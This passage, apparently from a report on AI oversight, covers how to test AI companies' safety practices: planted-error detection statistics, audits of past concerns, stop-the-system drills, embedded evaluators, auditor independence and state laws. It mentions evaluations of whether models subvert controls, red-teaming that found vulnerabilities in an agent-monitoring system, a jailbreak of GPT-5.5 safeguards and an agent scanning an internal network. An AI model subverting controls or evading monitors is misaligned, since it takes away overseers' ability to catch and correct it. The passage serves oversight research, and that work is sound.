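How much the result can prove depends on the number of planted errors. Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. Their true detection rate could be higher or lower, because they may have been lucky or unlucky with these 20. A standard way to calculate the likely range is the Wilson interval:

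(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval.

| Errors planted | Errors found | 95 per cent interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39 to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50 to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55 to 65% |
| 20 | 3 | 5 to 36% |
| 20 | 20 | 84 to 100% |

If a team finds 12 of 20 errors, the assessor cannot tell whether it generally misses most errors or catches more than three quarters. A test this small is much better at revealing failure than at proving success. A team that finds 3 of 20 is almost certainly missing more than half, but if the organisation requires a detection rate of 90 per cent, even finding all 20 is too little evidence. Reviewers would have to find 35 out of 35.

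Comparing one year with the next takes even more planted errors. A fall from 60 to 50 errors found out of 100 could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a fall of that size would take nearly 400 planted errors each year. Giving the same 20 errors to five reviewers does not produce 100 independent results, because all five may miss the same well-hidden error.

The easiest ways to cheat on the test are to plant obvious errors or to tell staff which week it will take place. Managers can also tell staff to flag more cases. In Gan and Gan's model, the most exposed organisation has a detection rate of 21.5 per cent when its checker first fails, if reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of sound cases. Letting them wrongly flag 20 per cent raises the detection rate to 50.6 per cent, even though they are no more skilled. The assessor should therefore set the acceptable rate of false alarms before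 the test.

Old cases also leak. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, administers one of its tests privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts for rotation. An assessor can do the same with planted errors.

#### What happened to past concerns?

A reviewer who finds an error still needs someone to act on it. To test whether this happens, the assessor collects concerns raised in the past year and picks 20 at random. The official register is one source, but chat channels, incident tickets and exit interviews are better because nobody has tidied them. For each concern, the records should show who decided how to respond, when and why, and whether the person who raised it heard back.

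Some warnings are wrong, so a high number of rejected concerns is not necessarily a bad result. The result is worse if concerns end without a decision, or if the person who decided had no power to stop anything. Staff can game this test by closing every entry with "noted" or by recording a concern only after they have solved it. The assessor should therefore ask the people who raised the concerns whether the file matches what they remember.

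Working backwards from known incidents also helps. An assessor who had done this with the Hugging Face attack would have found the warnings from May and June that never reached OpenAI's leaders.

#### Which documents changed a decision?

The assessor can check whether a safety document delayed or restricted any recent release, or changed a safeguard. Dated drafts are the best evidence because they show whether staff wrote the document before or after managers chose the launch date.

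If no document changed anything, the paperwork may be a formality, but a small sample is weak evidence of this. If good assessments change one release in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no changes in ten releases, but only a 4 per cent chance in 30. Developers may also fix problems early because they know an assessment is coming. Early drafts and interviews can reveal these fixes even though the final document doesn't.

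A company that expects this test can make trivial changes, such as rewording a warning or delaying a launch by a day when it was going to slip anyway. The assessor should ask what people had to give up for each change and who had argued against it. If a document has never required anyone to give anything up, it has probably not been tested.

#### Can staff stop a system when a key person is away?

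In the last test, the assessor sends the staff on duty a realistic alert, for example that an agent is scanning the internal network, and tells them that the head of safety is unreachable. The test should run without warning, at night or at a weekend, on a copy of a system that no customer depends on. The evidence is the time from the alert until every copy of the agent has stopped, as recorded in the logs.

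OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for ruling out a serious alert is one standard for judging the drill. The result is bad if the person on duty doesn't know whether she may stop the system, or keeps calling the absent manager. A company can make the result look better by choosing a small, simple system or by having an extra engineer ready that night. Comparing that night's staffing with the duty roster from an ordinary week would reveal the extra engineer.

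### What existing assessments can tell

Nuclear regulators and plant operators have reviewed safety culture for decades, usually through staff questionnaires, interviews, observation of work and searches of records. Ordinary inspections can miss a great deal. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Two years later, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the regulator's inspections and assessments had given an inaccurate picture of the plant, and recommended that the regulator develop a way to assess safety culture.

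Culture reviews are limited because staff know when the reviewers are coming, and a questionnaire measures only what people are willing to say. A team can also trust its managers and report every near miss but still be unable to find a planted error. At an AI company, a culture review would help with the tests on past concerns and on stopping a system, but would hardly help with the detection test.

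The AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI developers, relies partly on what companies say about themselves. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for the index, OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British government institutes and with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Another company preferred not to name the organisations it had used. Such answers put companies on record and allow comparison, but they don't show whether a company's reviewers had time to read the material. The answers also date from July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack.

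Assessments of governments have the same weakness. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from advanced AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public information can show that a country has a safety institute, but not whether anyone will think to contact it, as nobody did at first after the Medicare breach.

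AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, wants auditors to say how much their evidence can support. MINT Research reports that AVERI's founding framework, which has 47 co-authors, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. The levels would be useful here because they would give an assessor who has seen only published documents a standard way to say so.

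### Are the promised evaluators in place?

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. By late November Anthropic had largely done this with one organisation, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
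| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Four months, with pre-approved interviewees |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run |
| OpenAI, Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

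Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly question the redactions. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

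OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level'" access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and may ask for redactions. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That last term matters a good deal because at least one body above the company's managers will see everything the evaluators wrote.

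In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

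However, an employee who is not on Apollo's list cannot discuss anything substantive with the assessors until OpenAI has been told. Someone who believes managers ignored her warning is unlikely to come forward on those terms. According to thezvi, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

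These agreements mostly cover models and monitoring software. As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. METR's team at Anthropic could look into that, and is probably the only team in a position to run most of the six tests.

Narrow assessments can still find real faults. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a planted-error test of the software, but nobody has announced a similar test of the people who receive its alerts.

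Outsiders also need enough time to test the final version of a model. Britain's AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the final version.

### Who would do the work?

Evaluators recruit from the same small field as the companies they examine. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that Anthropic and OpenAI are now asking for support. Money is probably not the main constraint for METR, the best known of them, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

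Rules against leaks make the shortage worse. The companies fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* says that one measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. If six developers each hosted six evaluators for a year, and each evaluator then had to wait a year before going to another developer, keeping every post filled would take 72 people, or 12 per cent of the technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. The evaluators would also need experience, and hiring them from the developers' own safety teams would take away the people those teams most need.

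The companies' worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Six people may also be too few for one company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. He contrasts them with the resident teams of examiners at large banks. He is right if the task is to read everything. But a small team can learn much more than its size suggests if it draws random samples itself and has the right to see whatever it draws.

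### Do paid evaluators stay independent?

Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its joint business with Anthropic gives it a reason to want good news about Anthropic's models.

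An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Regulators could also assign AI evaluators at random and pay them from a central fund. Repeating the measurements is harder for AI, because two competent evaluators may reasonably disagree about what a model's behaviour means.

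Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the company for access. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether to invite it back. Such an evaluator may soften its criticism without anyone asking it to.

Some evidence counts against this fear. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the small sample and the wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access it has given any evaluator. This is one case, and an evaluator with a weaker reputation might have fared worse.

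### The White House accord and the state laws

OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi finds that plausible but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised two weeks before the accord.

States could require more. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report them for misconduct. Such a register could also help employees, who now have little legal protection if they give confidential information to an outside evaluator.

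Such laws might not last. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He thinks it would undo most of the main AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). After an outcry, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part restricting states and let them set standards for evaluators.

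The draft would also make it hard for outsiders to stop a developer. Only the Commerce Secretary could ask for a halt to training, which creates key-person dependence within government. The request could go to only one federal court, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin concedes that Anthropic has reasons to distrust broad federal powers, given its fights with the Trump administration, and suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court.

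A lawsuit can obtain evidence that no invited evaluator can. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can contest these allegations. In court, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, whether or not OpenAI has listed them.

### What a company can repair itself

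Outside evaluators can show that a capability is missing, but the company has to rebuild it. It can try four remedies, though the evidence for all of them is limited.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Little until someone uses it | Accident inquiries, no controlled studies |
| Cross-training | About 7 per cent of a small team's time in the first year | Arithmetic, assuming people leave independently |
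| Protected practice | Up to a sixth of reviewers' time | Studies of pilots and medical training, none of AI reviewers |
| Slower release | Lost revenue, perhaps a lost lead | Queueing arithmetic and case studies |

The least disruptive remedy is to give the person on duty the authority to stop a system. If staff stop something ten times a year, for half a day each time, the company loses five days of experiments, even if nine of the ten alarms are false. Nobody can say how many accidents this authority prevents, because the evidence comes from disasters in which people had doubts but could not get others to act on them. Staff will also be unwilling to use the authority if the first person to stop a valuable test by mistake suffers for it, so a board should ask what happened to that person.

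Cross-training takes more time, but one can estimate its benefit. In the earlier example of six evaluators with eight tasks, three backups cut the yearly chance of losing a task from 51 to 17 per cent. If each backup takes four weeks of the learner's time and two of the expert's, all three take 18 of the team's about 276 person-weeks a year. The team has to repeat part of the training whenever the tests change.

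Protected practice has the best research behind it, though none of that research is about AI. Gan and Gan cite McGaghie and colleagues (2011), who found that medical simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Designed exercises may therefore replace some routine work, and a company can start with far fewer hours than the reactor operators' rule requires. It should pay for practice only after a planted-error test has shown that reviewers' skills are weak, because practice does not help reviewers who are competent but overloaded.

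Slower release is by far the most expensive remedy. For the team that could properly review 450 decisions a day but received 800, the company would have to cut the number by 55 per cent, to 360, so that the team could work at a comfortable 80 per cent of capacity. Sending reviewers only the riskiest decisions would usually cost less, if the company can tell which those are. If it cannot, it has to slow down or accept that some of the work will go unchecked. A pause also has to give people time to repair something, as Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training exercises did.
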